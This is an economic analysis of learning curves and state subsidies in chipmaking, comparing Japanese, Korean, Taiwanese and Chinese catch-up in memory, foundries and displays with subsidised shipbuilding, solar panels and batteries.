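When the economists assumed that a foundry learns only from its own output at the same node, they estimated a learning rate of 4.5 per cent. Adding its output at other nodes raised the rate to 12.4 per cent, and adding foreign output raised it to 22.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 16 to 28 per cent. They estimated α at 0.18 and μ at 0.14. The value of μ means that a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from a foreign wafer at the same node. But foreign foundries together have often made more than seven times as many wafers as a single foundry, so their output can add more to its experience than its own output does.

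Both studies calculate the learning rate as 1 − 2^g, so the 20 and 22 per cent figures are comparable. In both, the rate is the fall in costs when combined experience doubles, so a foundry that doubles only its own output gains less. Suppose a foundry has made 100 units at a node and 200 at other nodes, while foreign foundries have made 1,000 at the same node. Its combined experience is about 100 + 36 + 140 = 276. If it makes another 100 units at the node while other foundries make none, its combined experience rises to 376 and its costs fall by about 11 per cent, half the learning rate.

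Irwin and Klenow found stronger spillovers between firms. In their data, a firm learned about three times as much from its own output as from a rival's, and it made no difference whether the rival was in the same country. Little of this learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next, with a meaningful effect in only two of seven cases. This hurts newcomers but also helps them, because a leader's experience with old chips is less useful when a new generation arrives. Seven new firms entered the DRAM market with the 64K generation, and five left.

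The estimated learning rate of 22 per cent depends heavily on why China's prices were low. At the 90-nanometre node, Taiwanese and Japanese foundries started with high prices and cut them quickly. Chinese foundries entered later at much lower prices, which then fell slowly. Goldberg and colleagues infer from the low starting prices that China had already learned from the leaders, but China could instead have subsidised the first years of production at each node. The economists say they cannot rule this out, but note that other latecomers also entered at low prices. This only partly answers the objection, since by their own account nearly every chip-producing country has subsidised the industry. If early subsidies explain much of the pattern, the true learning rate could be closer to 12 per cent.

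The estimates have also changed substantially between versions of the study. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), which summarises an early version, gives learning rates of 3.4 per cent within a node and 4.7 per cent when foundries also learn from their other nodes. It describes the second figure as a rate per year, apparently by mistake. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025), a slide deck from October 2025, puts the rate with foreign learning at 44 per cent, with an interval of 21 to 60. The central estimate had fallen by half four months later.

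The account of how foundries learn has changed too. In a Taipei Times (2024) commentary, one of the economists wrote that learning was more specific to the firm than to the node, so TSMC's strength lay in carrying its knowledge from one technology to the next. In the 2026 version, experience at the same node counts most. This matters for China because it has made many more wafers at old nodes than at the ones AI chips need. With α at 0.18, a wafer made at an old node adds less than a fifth as much useful experience as one made at the node in question.

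### Closing a 3.4-fold gap through practice

Suppose that the 3.4-fold gap in price for the same arithmetic were entirely a gap in production cost, and that lack of experience caused all of it. At a learning rate of 22 per cent, each doubling of the follower's experience relative to the leader's multiplies the gap by 0.78. The number of doublings needed is

ln 3.4 / −ln 0.78 ≈ 4.9,

and 2^4.9 is about 30. The follower would therefore need a 30-fold increase in experience relative to the leader. If the leader doubled its own experience in the meantime, the follower would need a 60-fold increase, and if both doubled theirs every year the gap would never close.

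The answer depends heavily on the learning rate. The last column uses the eightfold gap in production cost from the earlier example with profit margins.

| Learning rate | Where it comes from | Rise in relative experience to close a 3.4-fold gap | To close an 8-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | Goldberg and colleagues, 2026, no foreign learning | 600-fold | 53,000-fold |
| 16.4% | Low end of their 2026 interval | 110-fold | 3,100-fold |
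| 20% | Irwin and Klenow, average | 45-fold | 640-fold |
| 22% | Goldberg and colleagues, 2026, central estimate | 30-fold | 330-fold |
| 27.9% | High end of their 2026 interval | 13-fold | 80-fold |
| 44% | Goldberg and colleagues, 2025 | 4-fold | 12-fold |

These figures are not forecasts, partly because inexperience is only part of Huawei's disadvantage. Without EUV machines, SMIC needs extra printing passes. Practice can reduce the defects in each pass but does not remove the need for it, so the cost of these passes belongs in c₀, the part of the learning curve that experience does not change. SMIC also cannot match TSMC's transistor density by making more wafers on its existing process.

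Goldberg and colleagues' estimates are also for logic wafers, which account for a fairly small part of the cost of an AI chip, since most of the cost is memory. If logic dies were a fifth of the total, a 22 per cent fall in their cost would make the finished chip only about 4 per cent cheaper. Irwin and Klenow's results are more relevant to memory, but their data end in 1992 and do not cover the difficult work of stacking dies to make HBM.

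Learning is also specific to a node, so chipmakers lose part of their experience whenever they move to a new one. This may give SMIC a small advantage. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay with closely related 5-to-7-nanometre processes until at least 2030, so it could keep improving its yields while TSMC moves to new nodes. TSMC accepts lower yields at first because each new node fits more transistors into the same area.

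Finally, the data on logic chips end in 2019, three years before the H100 came out. Most wafers in the survey went into chips smaller and simpler than an Ascend. The yield formula suggests that a foundry's costs could fall faster than the survey implies as it learns to make very large dies.

### When foreign knowledge stops flowing

Goldberg and colleagues cannot tell from their data how learning spreads between countries. They suggest that chip designers carry knowledge between foundries when they order from more than one, and that equipment makers do so when they sell to more than one. If TSMC and ASML improve a production step together, for example, ASML's other customers may benefit. Foundries also license technology, form joint ventures and hire each other's engineers. Companies and governments can block most of these channels, so a country cannot count on the spillovers that earlier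 latecomers enjoyed.

The foundry in the earlier example had an experience of 276, of which 140 came from abroad. If it were cut off from foreign knowledge and foreign foundries then doubled their output, it would keep what it had already learned but learn nothing from the increase. Its costs would end up about 16 per cent higher than if the knowledge had kept flowing.

Being cut off from foreign knowledge does more damage at a new node. A foundry that has made 200 units at other nodes, but none at the new one, would start with an experience of about 176 if it could learn from 1,000 foreign units, but only 36 if it could not. Without that foreign knowledge, its starting costs would be nearly 80 per cent higher, but it would learn more from its own production. Its first 100 units would cut its costs by about 38 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a foundry with foreign knowledge. After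 those 100 units, its costs would be only 29 per cent higher than the other foundry's.

Cutting off foreign knowledge therefore makes catching up more expensive and gives a government more reason to subsidise domestic production. While knowledge flows freely, Chinese subsidies that raise SMIC's output should slightly lower costs in Taiwan and South Korea too, but once that flow stops, nearly all the learning that China pays for stays in China.

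The calculation assumes the isolated foundry can make the 100 units. If the cut-off includes machines it cannot replace, it has no production to learn from.

### What governments pay for

A production subsidy pays a foundry for each wafer or chip it makes. This lowers the cost of every extra unit, so the foundry can cut its price, sell more and gain experience. That experience lowers its costs again in the next period. Thurk, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Industrial Subsidies When There Is Learning-by-Doing*, call this effect a "fiscal multiplier", though they find that international competition for buyers weakens it. The multiplier can be large if buyers are sensitive to price. By the 2026 estimates, a foundry that cuts its price at one node by 1 per cent sells roughly 16 per cent more wafers at that node, if its rivals do not respond.

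Huawei's position is different because it already has more orders than it can fill. If the government paid it a bonus for each Ascend chip, it would not need to cut prices, and the bonus would increase production only if Huawei or its suppliers spent it on expanding capacity.

Large companies can accept lower profits at first while they learn to make chips at lower cost. Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, recalled that his division at Texas Instruments cut prices every quarter in the late 1960s, even when the market did not require it, to win orders and lower its costs through production experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese wafers would have been about 9 per cent more expensive if foundries had ignored the value of future learning. If a company captures all the benefits of its own learning, economists see little need for a subsidy on efficiency grounds. But a newcomer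 without TSMC's profits may not be able to afford the early losses, and a government that wants a secure supply of chips may cover those losses even if the investment never earns a commercial return.

The same study estimates production subsidies from cost differences that nothing else in its model explains. By this estimate, costs in China were about 6 per cent lower than in Taiwan, close to the figures for Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Cheap land or electricity could explain some of that difference. Even if it was all subsidy, 6 per cent is tiny next to a 3.4-fold gap, so production subsidies on the scale of 2004 to 2019 could matter only through the learning they paid for. The estimate leaves out most of the money that governments spend on building factories.

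Investment subsidies help pay for chip factories and their machines. Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new plant at around $20 billion. If the owner writes that off over five years and the plant processes 50,000 wafers a month, the building and machines cost about $6,700 per wafer. At half that output, they cost about $13,300. If a government pays half the cost of the plant, the owner saves about $3,300 per wafer at full output. The support may be a grant, a tax break or a cheap loan, or the state may buy shares and accept a lower return than a private investor would. The OECD found that share purchases on such below-market terms made up much of the support for Chinese chip firms. Unlike a payment per wafer, a construction grant does not reduce the cost of processing one more wafer, but the factory might not be built without it.

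An entry subsidy helps new firms start up. More competitors may bring more ideas, and they make a country less dependent on one company's success. But they also divide production experience among more firms. Suppose five new firms make 20 units each, instead of one domestic firm making 100. If each unit made by a domestic rival adds 0.28 times as much experience as a unit the firm makes itself, which is Irwin and Klenow's average estimate, each firm has the experience of only about 42 units. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, its costs are about 30 per cent higher than the single firm's would have been. In Chinese shipbuilding, entry subsidies were the most wasteful kind.

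Research subsidies pay for new processes, machines and designs. They can lower c₀, for example by making a step unnecessary, which practice on the old process cannot do. The benefit is less certain and usually takes longer, and once a new process leaves the laboratory, the foundry has to learn again how to raise its yield. Many programmes combine research with other aims. Of the 58 semiconductor policies from 2010 to 2022 that Goldberg and colleagues identified, 34 aimed to improve or expand production and 30 supported research or training, with some doing both.

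Governments can also buy chips to help producers learn. The US military bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits made in 1965, which let American firms practise mass production before they had many civilian customers. A government that requires its own agencies or state-owned companies to use domestic AI chips gives producers a similar guaranteed market, but much of the burden falls on the users, who must use slower chips.

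## How did subsidised catch-up go in memory chips, displays and foundries?

Since the 1970s, state-backed companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China have tried to catch up with established makers of memory chips, display panels and logic chips. Japanese and Korean memory makers took the lead within about ten years of their main push. TSMC needed about thirty years to take the lead in logic chips, and SMIC is still behind after twenty-six. Other projects collapsed before reaching mass production.

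### Japanese memory, 1976 to 1986

Japanese companies started making DRAM almost as early as American ones. NEC had a 1K chip, which stores about a thousand bits, in 1971. But according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the country's 4K and 16K chips were far behind US designs. In 1976 the government brought Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba into a joint research programme. It ran until 1979 and cost about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, according to Japan's economy ministry, METI. Researchers from the rival firms worked in one laboratory on methods for making finer circuits, which all five firms needed, while the firms kept competing to sell chips.

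Much of the underlying technology was American. From the 1950s METI's predecessor, MITI, decided which Japanese companies could license it. Goldberg and colleagues report that in 40 per cent of cases the ministry forced contract changes that favoured the Japanese side.

Japan's share of the world DRAM market rose quickly from under 30 per cent in 1978 to a peak of 75 per cent in 1986, while the American share fell from 70 to 20 per cent. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, dates Japanese dominance to 1981–82, five or six years after the research programme began.

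Direct subsidies to Japanese chipmakers were small. METI puts them at no more than 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the companies' sales, against 1.3 to 4.1 per cent for Chinese chip companies between 2009 and 2017. The Japanese estimate is rough because METI inferred it from an accounting line for miscellaneous income. Japanese chipmakers also had help not counted in these figures. They belonged to business groups whose banks lent them money to keep building through downturns, and they faced little foreign competition at home. US firms had 88 per cent of their own home market for 16K chips and 72 per cent of the market in third countries, but less than 13 per cent of the Japanese market.

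Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, tried to work out how much that closed market mattered. In their model, a company decides how much factory capacity K to build at the start of a chip generation. Its yield then improves with the number of batches it processes, so its output at time t is

x(t) = K^(1+θ) × t^θ.

In the model, θ is about 0.39, based on a US government estimate of the learning curve. At that value, a company that doubles its capacity gets about 2.6 times as many working chips, and each one costs about a quarter less. Guaranteed sales at home justify a bigger factory, which lowers the cost of the chips the company exports.

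The two economists modelled the industry as six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones. To reproduce the low American share of the Japanese market, they had to assume a hidden trade barrier equivalent to a 26 per cent tariff. When they removed the barrier from the model, the Japanese firms lost sales at home, so they built less capacity, which raised their costs and lost them more sales. Eventually no Japanese firm found it worth entering the market, and seven American firms supplied everyone. The price in Japan fell from $1.47 to $1.37 a chip. On this account, protection created an export industry but left Japan as a whole worse off, because buyers paid more and the protected firms earned no extra profit to offset that.

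Baldwin and Krugman had doubts about their own model. With learning as strong as they assumed, ordinary competition would have left only two profitable firms, yet the market had nine large ones. To explain this, they had to assume that firms held back sales to an implausible degree. Perhaps large producers had less of a cost advantage than the model assumes, in which case the Japanese firms might have survived in an open market. Irwin and Klenow later found that memory makers also learned from their rivals' output, which supports this possibility. The model also treats the 16K generation in isolation, so it leaves out any benefit to Japan's 64K chips. Protection could have been decisive for the Japanese firms, but the simulation can't establish that it was.

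American chipmakers fought Japanese competition mainly with help from the US government. In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop selling chips at unfairly low prices and to help foreign firms win 20 per cent of its market within five years. President Reagan decided in 1987 that Japan had broken the agreement, and announced 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of its exports. From 1988 the US Defense Department also gave $100 million a year to SEMATECH, a research consortium of 14 American chip companies. Foreign firms reached 20 per cent of the Japanese market in late 1992. But Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, point out that the agreement also kept chip prices up, which helped new producers in other countries enter the market profitably.

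### Korean memory from 1983

Samsung developed its first 64K memory chip in 1983, nine years after entering the semiconductor business. This cut its lag behind the American and Japanese leaders from ten years to four, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*. Samsung built its factory in six months, when two to three years was normal. Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar had together invested about 450 billion won in chips by the end of 1984, or roughly $550 million at the time, according to 주 (2019).

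The three Korean groups bought much of their technology. In 1983, Samsung licensed technology from Micron in the United States and Sharp in Japan. Goldberg and colleagues cite a count of 22 such alliances between the three groups and foreign firms from 1983 to 1985, and each group also bought American companies to get their engineers. The Korean government provided cheap credit, exclusive licences and protection from imports, and paid for most of the country's semiconductor research through the 1980s.

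In 1991 a state-coordinated Korean programme with 1,400 participants produced a 16-megabit chip. ETRI, the government institute that led much of this research, says Korea drew level with Japan with that chip. ETRI is not a neutral source, but Chuma and Hashimoto (2008), in *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization*, also put Samsung in the lead from the next generation, the 64-megabit chip, which Korea developed in 1993. Japan's share of the standard DRAM market fell from over 70 per cent around 1990 to about 10 per cent.

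Some incumbents welcomed the Koreans. Chin Dae-Je, an engineer who left IBM to join Samsung, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars* that IBM gave him a two-month bonus and told him it wanted a strong competitor to Japan. Micron had licensed its technology to Samsung but later, in 1992, asked for US import duties on Korean memory. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the United States, the European Union and Japan all imposed duties to offset Korean subsidies. By then Samsung and Hyundai were among the ten largest chip companies in the world.

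### TSMC and SMIC

Taiwan had no large conglomerates that could take on this kind of risk, so the government began with its own laboratory. In the mid-1970s it set up a pilot plant with help from the American company RCA. It then moved the technology into private firms through licences and spin-offs, including TSMC. The government put $100 million into TSMC's first foundry in 1987, and the Dutch company Philips contributed money, technology and orders.

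TSMC started well behind the leading manufacturers, but as a foundry it didn't have to compete with them directly, and American chip designers had good reason to help it improve. By 2010 it was the world's third-largest chip company by revenue. It took the technical lead only around 2018, thirty-one years after it was founded, when it began mass production at 7 nanometres. It took the lead then partly because Intel had made mistakes and was years late with an equivalent process.

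SMIC copied TSMC's business model in 2000. It hired heavily from TSMC, paid two large settlements over TSMC's trade secrets, and licensed a 45-nanometre process from IBM. Bown and Wang cite an OECD finding that government support for SMIC exceeded 30 per cent of its annual revenue over a five-year period. Yet SMIC didn't gain on TSMC between the 14-nanometre and 7-nanometre nodes. It began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC reached a similar node. Huawei phones with SMIC's 7-nanometre-class chips went on sale in 2023, five years after phones with TSMC's.

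To explain this, Bown and Wang stress China's late start, its shortage of experienced staff and, more recently, export controls. Goldberg and colleagues favour the political scientist John Minnich's argument that China lacked bargaining power. Until the 2010s, most of the chips China bought went into products for export, so foreign chip firms had little need to trade their technology for access to Chinese consumers. Foreign carmakers did need that access, and China got far more technology from them.

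### Displays

Japanese companies made nearly all liquid-crystal display (LCD) panels in the early 1990s. Korean companies built new factories during the downturns of that decade and overtook the Japanese around 2000. Taiwanese companies entered at about the same time, using technology licensed from Japanese companies. Their Japanese partners wanted to earn income from old technology and gain low-cost allies against the Koreans, much as IBM had wanted a rival to Japan.

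China's BOE entered the LCD industry in 2003 by buying the LCD business of Hydis, a struggling offshoot of Hyundai, for about $380 million. The purchase included Hydis's patents and engineers. The city of Hefei later became one of BOE's main backers. It took a large stake in the company and then drew suppliers to the area around it, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. By about 2018, BOE was the largest maker of big LCD panels. Samsung stopped making LCD panels in 2022 and concentrated on newer OLED displays, where it was still ahead.

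Newcomers to the display industry could buy the newest machines from Japanese and American suppliers. Each new generation of factory processed larger sheets of glass and cut more screens from each sheet, so a company with a new plant could have lower costs than an experienced rival with an old one. A government could therefore help a newcomer close most of the gap with established firms by paying for a new plant. SMIC can't catch up this way in chipmaking without EUV machines.

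### Chinese memory: CXMT and YMTC

Hefei used the same approach with CXMT, which it launched in 2016 with the chip entrepreneur Zhu Yiming. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominated DRAM at the time and owned most of the patents. CXMT got its technology from Qimonda, a German memory maker that had gone bankrupt in 2009. It obtained a large archive of Qimonda's technical documents and hired former Qimonda engineers, including Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had led development of the type of memory cell CXMT uses. In 2019 it licensed Qimonda's patents from the Canadian-owned firm that had bought them. Some know-how may also have come from existing rivals, as Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

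Hefei's investment companies paid 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase of CXMT's project. They then accepted years of losses, including 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024, according to Yicai's *Chipmaker CXMT Is Cleared for Chinese Mainland's Biggest IPO in Four Years* (2026). In 2023 CXMT's production costs were more than double its sales. It made its first annual profit in 2025, nine years after it started, and still had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan. In July 2026 it raised more than that by selling shares, at least 57.9 billion yuan, according to TrendForce (2026).

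CXMT has not caught up on cost, despite its apparent success. Wang and colleagues estimate that it spends over 30 per cent more than the leaders to make each bit of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary memory. The AI boom had pushed memory prices so high that CXMT still had an operating margin of about 70 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, compared with Samsung's 81 per cent. So for every 100 yuan of sales, CXMT had costs of about 30 yuan and Samsung had 19. If prices fell by 70 per cent and costs stayed the same, CXMT would only break even, while Samsung would keep a margin of more than a third. Memory prices have fallen further than that before, dropping during 1985 to as little as a tenth of their level a year earlier.

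CXMT's share of global DRAM sales doubled from 4 to 8 per cent between the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). YMTC, which also started in 2016, has gone further in flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. It had over 10 per cent of that market by early 2026, according to Caixin's *Big Questions Loom as China's Memory Chipmakers Prepare Blockbuster IPOs* (2026). YMTC had matched the leaders in layer count within six years, when it began selling a 232-layer flash chip in 2022 at about the same time as Micron.

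The United States has responded very differently to China than it did to Japan. In the 1980s chip companies led the campaign for trade restrictions. Bown, in *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war*, describes the industry as a reluctant participant in the later conflict with China. The United States now relies mainly on refusing to sell machines and technology, whereas in the 1980s it relied mainly on tariffs on finished goods.

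### Jinhua, Hongxin and Unigroup

Fujian Jinhua was started in the same year as CXMT, also to make DRAM and with similar state backing. It planned a factory costing more than $5 billion and got its technology through a partnership with UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. Micron accused the partners of stealing its designs. In October 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. Engineers from the American equipment makers left the factory, and work stopped before mass production. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020. An American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024, but by then it had lost its chance to become a major memory maker.

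Wuhan Hongxin failed without any US action against it. Its founders announced in 2017 that they would spend about 128 billion yuan on factories for 14-nanometre and then 7-nanometre logic chips. They had no record in chipmaking and put in little of their own money. They did recruit Chiang Shang-yi, who had run research at TSMC, and bought an ASML lithography machine, which they then used as collateral for a bank loan. The money ran out in 2020. The local government took over the company and dismissed the staff the following year, before Hongxin had made any chips for sale.

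Tsinghua Unigroup was a much bigger company, a state-backed group that borrowed heavily to buy chip companies. It tried to buy Micron in 2015, but American opposition blocked the deal. The OECD found that Unigroup, like SMIC, received support worth over 30 per cent of its revenue. In November 2020 it defaulted on a bond of 1.3 billion yuan, and it later passed to new owners in a court-supervised restructuring. Unigroup counts as both a failure and a success, because it wasted a great deal of public money but also produced YMTC, one of China's better chip companies, which kept operating throughout.

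### Does a chip industry need foreign technology?

Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. The cases above all fit that finding. Taiwan got technology from RCA, Samsung from Micron and Sharp, and CXMT from what was left of Qimonda.

The finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because all these countries could get foreign technology and chose it as cheaper than reinventing everything. We can't tell from their histories how a country would have fared without it. The closest test is the Soviet bloc, which faced Western export controls throughout the Cold War. East Germany presented a working 1-megabit memory chip in 1988, two years after Toshiba began mass-producing them. It had spent enormous sums and relied on smuggled equipment, and it never reached mass production. That supports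 Goldberg and colleagues, but East Germany was a small planned economy with few customers, while China has a vast electronics industry and far more engineers.

CXMT needed foreign technology but could get it without its competitors' consent, by buying a bankrupt company's patents and hiring engineers from other companies. A policy of denying China technology has to stop those transfers as well as official licences. Machines are easier to withhold. Caixin describes CXMT's reliance on imported lithography equipment as a continuing risk, and no maker of EUV machines has gone bankrupt, so China can't acquire that technology the same way.

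### Successes and failures compared

| Case | Start of main push | First competitive product | Cost parity or lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese memory | 1976 | about 1978 | 1981–82 |
| Korean memory | 1983 | mid-1980s | 1991–93 |
| TSMC | 1987 | late 1980s, on older nodes | about 2018 |
| BOE, displays | 2003 | about 2011 | about 2018 |
| SMIC | 2000 | early 2000s, on older nodes | not reached |
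| CXMT | 2016 | about 2019 | not reached |
| YMTC | 2016 | about 2020 | level on layers in 2022, cost unclear |
| Fujian Jinhua | 2016 | none | stopped in 2018–19 |
| Wuhan Hongxin | 2017 | none | closed in 2021 |

The starting dates in this table make the fast cases look faster than they were. Samsung entered the chip business in 1974 and NEC was selling DRAM by 1972, so both had years of practice before their starting dates.

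The successes didn't consistently receive more state money than the failures. Relative to sales, Japan's direct subsidies were tiny, while SMIC and Unigroup received far more. The type of product seems to matter a good deal. Memory chips and display panels are largely interchangeable, so a newcomer can win customers with a lower price. Designers of logic chips can't switch foundries so easily, and using an older node makes their chips much slower and less power-efficient. The successful companies also had backers (Japanese banks, Korean conglomerates or the city of Hefei) who kept investing through long losses, whereas Hongxin's backers ran out of money before its factory was finished.

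Jinhua and CXMT are the most useful comparison because they were alike in so many ways. Jinhua lost its foreign suppliers before it had learned to make chips, whereas CXMT kept buying foreign machines for years and could cite a patent licence. One pair of companies is weak evidence, but it suggests that cutting a chipmaker off from foreign suppliers does the most damage when it happens early.

Huawei and its suppliers resemble several of these cases. They have patient state backing, and US export controls give Huawei a protected home market of the kind Baldwin and Krugman studied. But Huawei's position is closer to the foundry cases than to Samsung's or BOE's in that an AI chip is a logic chip and is tied to its maker's software.

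Samsung, TSMC and BOE, the companies usually cited as evidence that China is bound to catch up, are famous because they succeeded. Many others had public support and failed. Japan's government helped to rescue the memory maker Elpida in 2009, but the company went bankrupt three years later. Leading firms have also lost their position. Baldwin and Krugman's list of the main producers of 16K memory includes Intel, Texas Instruments, NEC and Toshiba, but none of the three companies that dominated DRAM by 2016.

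## How did it go in ships, solar panels and batteries?

We can't tell from the histories of Samsung, TSMC and BOE how much of their success came from state support, because nobody can observe how they would have done without it. For ships, solar panels and electric-car batteries, economists have tried to estimate what would have happened without the subsidies. In all three industries, support greatly increased Chinese output. Production experience also made batteries and solar panels cheaper, but the economists found no such effect in ships.

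### Finding hidden subsidies in shipbuilding

China built less than 10 per cent of the world's ships around 2000. In 2002 its premier, Zhu Rongji, said the country hoped to become the largest shipbuilder by 2015, and the five-year plan that began in 2006 named shipbuilding a strategic industry. Shipyards got cheap land, loans and steel, and state-directed banks lent money to ship buyers. International trade agreements prohibit many such subsidies, so governments rarely publish the amounts. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, inferred the amounts from the shipyards' behaviour.

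They assumed that a yard takes orders until the cost of building one more ton equals the revenue it brings in:

P + q × ∂P/∂q = MC.

P is the price per ton, q is the yard's output and MC is the cost of the extra ton. The middle term, which is small and negative, accounts for the yard's own output pushing down the price. The economists had quarterly prices and orders for 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards, so they could solve for the costs. If Chinese yards suddenly take many more orders while ship prices, steel prices and the yards' equipment stay the same, either building ships has become cheaper for them or someone else is paying part of the cost.

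On this reasoning, the state covered 14 to 18 per cent of the average ship price from 2006 to 2008. Existing yards invested as if the state paid 27 per cent of the cost of new capital before 2009 and 46 per cent from 2009. New yards opened as if the state paid half to two-thirds of their start-up costs.

Like Goldberg and colleagues' estimates for chips, this method counts any unexplained fall in costs as a subsidy. Kalouptsidi had checked for other causes in an earlier study, described in Microeconomic Insights' *China’s hidden shipbuilding subsidies and their impact on its industrial dominance*. Chinese costs dropped by 13 to 20 per cent in 2006, while costs in Japan, South Korea and Europe showed no similar drop. Chinese yards that existed before 2001 also showed the drop, so newer technology at new yards can't explain it. The evidence on entry subsidies is less clear, because the estimate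 includes the value of faster licensing, which costs a government very little. The total is therefore better read as the value of the help than as money spent.

### What China got for $91 billion

That total comes to 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) between 2006 and 2013, nearly half the industry's revenue in those years. The subsidies raised China's world market share by 42 per cent, from about 29 per cent of the market to 42 per cent. China's actual share of orders rose much more, from 14 per cent in 2003 to 53 per cent in 2009, according to *Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2024). However, it would have grown without subsidies too.

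About 30 per cent of the extra Chinese output added to the world's supply of ships, and the other 70 per cent replaced ships that rivals, mainly Japanese and South Korean yards, would have built. The price of bulk carriers, which transport goods such as grain and iron ore, fell by about 10 per cent at first and 17 per cent after 2009. Shipowners gained 290 billion yuan from lower prices, but most of that went to owners outside China, because Chinese owners placed less than a tenth of the world's orders. Chinese yards' gross profits rose by 153 billion yuan, about a quarter of the support they received.

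Barwick and colleagues also simulated the industry to 2050, using each kind of subsidy separately and then all of them together.

| Type of subsidy | Support, 2006–13 (billion yuan) | Extra lifetime profit per yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 156 | 0.50 |
| Investment | 37 | 0.74 |
| Entry | 431 | 0.32 |
| All together | 624 | 0.18 |

The combined return is lower than the return on any one subsidy alone because the subsidies made each other's effects worse. Cheap land drew in small, inefficient yards, and production subsidies then kept them open. The number of active Chinese yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020. The support was also poorly timed, with 90 per cent of it coming during the boom of 2006 to 2008, when expansion was most expensive. In the simulations, production and investment subsidies returned 70 per cent if paid only in the slump that followed, and 38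 per cent if paid only in the boom.

The economists found no sign that practice made shipbuilding cheaper, either within a yard or across the industry. Costs tended to rise with past output. The technology for bulk carriers and tankers is decades old, which left little to learn. Yards may have had more to learn about the most advanced ships, such as gas carriers, but Chinese yards had too few orders for them for the economists to test this. Japanese and South Korean companies held most of the patents and know-how.

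### Solar panels

China's solar industry began as an export business supported by city and provincial governments, according to *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute. The central government created a large home market only after European countries withdrew subsidies for installing panels following the 2008 financial crisis. European governments had therefore helped pay for the industry's early growth.

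Solar subsidies in China gave economists something close to an experiment, because cities introduced them at different times and most never did. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found that 43 of 358 Chinese cities adopted solar subsidies between 2007 and 2020. They compared each one with a weighted mix of unsubsidised cities whose solar industries had been growing in the same way. Patenting by solar companies rose by 64 per cent in the subsidised cities, and output, exports and the number of companies also rose.

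Solar companies in neighbouring cities also patented more, according to results that Banares-Sanchez and colleagues presented in July 2026. This suggests that the spread of knowledge helped those companies more than any loss of business hurt them.

The economists estimated the national effect with a model of the whole industry, in which subsidies account for 45 per cent of the growth in innovation, 38 per cent of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in prices. The modelled price falls by 50 per cent between 2006 and 2020 with subsidies and by 25 per cent without them. The model seems to understate the fall, since the actual world price of panels fell by 91 per cent between 2004 and 2019.

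Banares-Sanchez and colleagues calculate that each dollar of solar subsidy produced $1.65 in benefits for China, excluding any benefit to the climate. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 18 cents for ships, because it counts extra revenue while the shipbuilding figure counts extra profit. Production and investment subsidies for ships brought in about $1.50 in revenue per dollar. The solar economists justify counting revenue by arguing that companies spend most of it on Chinese workers, machines and materials. But those workers and materials could have produced something else, so counting all of the revenue as a benefit is generous.

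China's share of world solar cell production rose from almost nothing in 2005 to 60 per cent in 2013 and 80 per cent in 2020, according to figures cited by Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025) in *The Power of Industrial Policy*. They find that the foreign companies most exposed to Chinese competition later patented less. Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest cell maker, filed for insolvency in 2012, and SolarWorld, another German rival, did the same in 2017. Chinese companies failed too, including Suntech, which had been the world's largest panel maker before it defaulted in 2013.

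Most of the surviving solar manufacturers are still losing money. Six of China's biggest solar companies lost about 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026). In a wider count, 魏 (2026), *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*, found that 19 of 22 main manufacturers made a loss. One of the 19, Longi, has lost money for 12 quarters in a row. 魏 blames a rush to build factories that began in 2020, the last year in Banares-Sanchez and colleagues' data. Their $1.65 figure therefore leaves out the later losses, and a measure based on revenue would have missed them anyway.

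### Batteries

The best evidence that subsidies can lower real costs by giving manufacturers more practice comes from batteries. Battery makers keep their costs secret, so *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from the prices of electric cars sold in 13 countries between 2013 and 2020, using data on which supplier made each model's battery. Experienced suppliers had lower costs, but that alone doesn't show that experience reduced them, because a supplier with low costs will also win more orders and gain more experience.

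The economists got around this by using subsidies for car buyers. When a country made its subsidies more generous, the companies supplying batteries for cars sold there gained orders for reasons unrelated to their own efficiency. If their costs then fell faster than other suppliers' costs, experience was the likely cause. The economists estimate that a supplier's costs fell by 9.2 per cent each time its cumulative output doubled (an earlier version of the study estimated 7.5 per cent).

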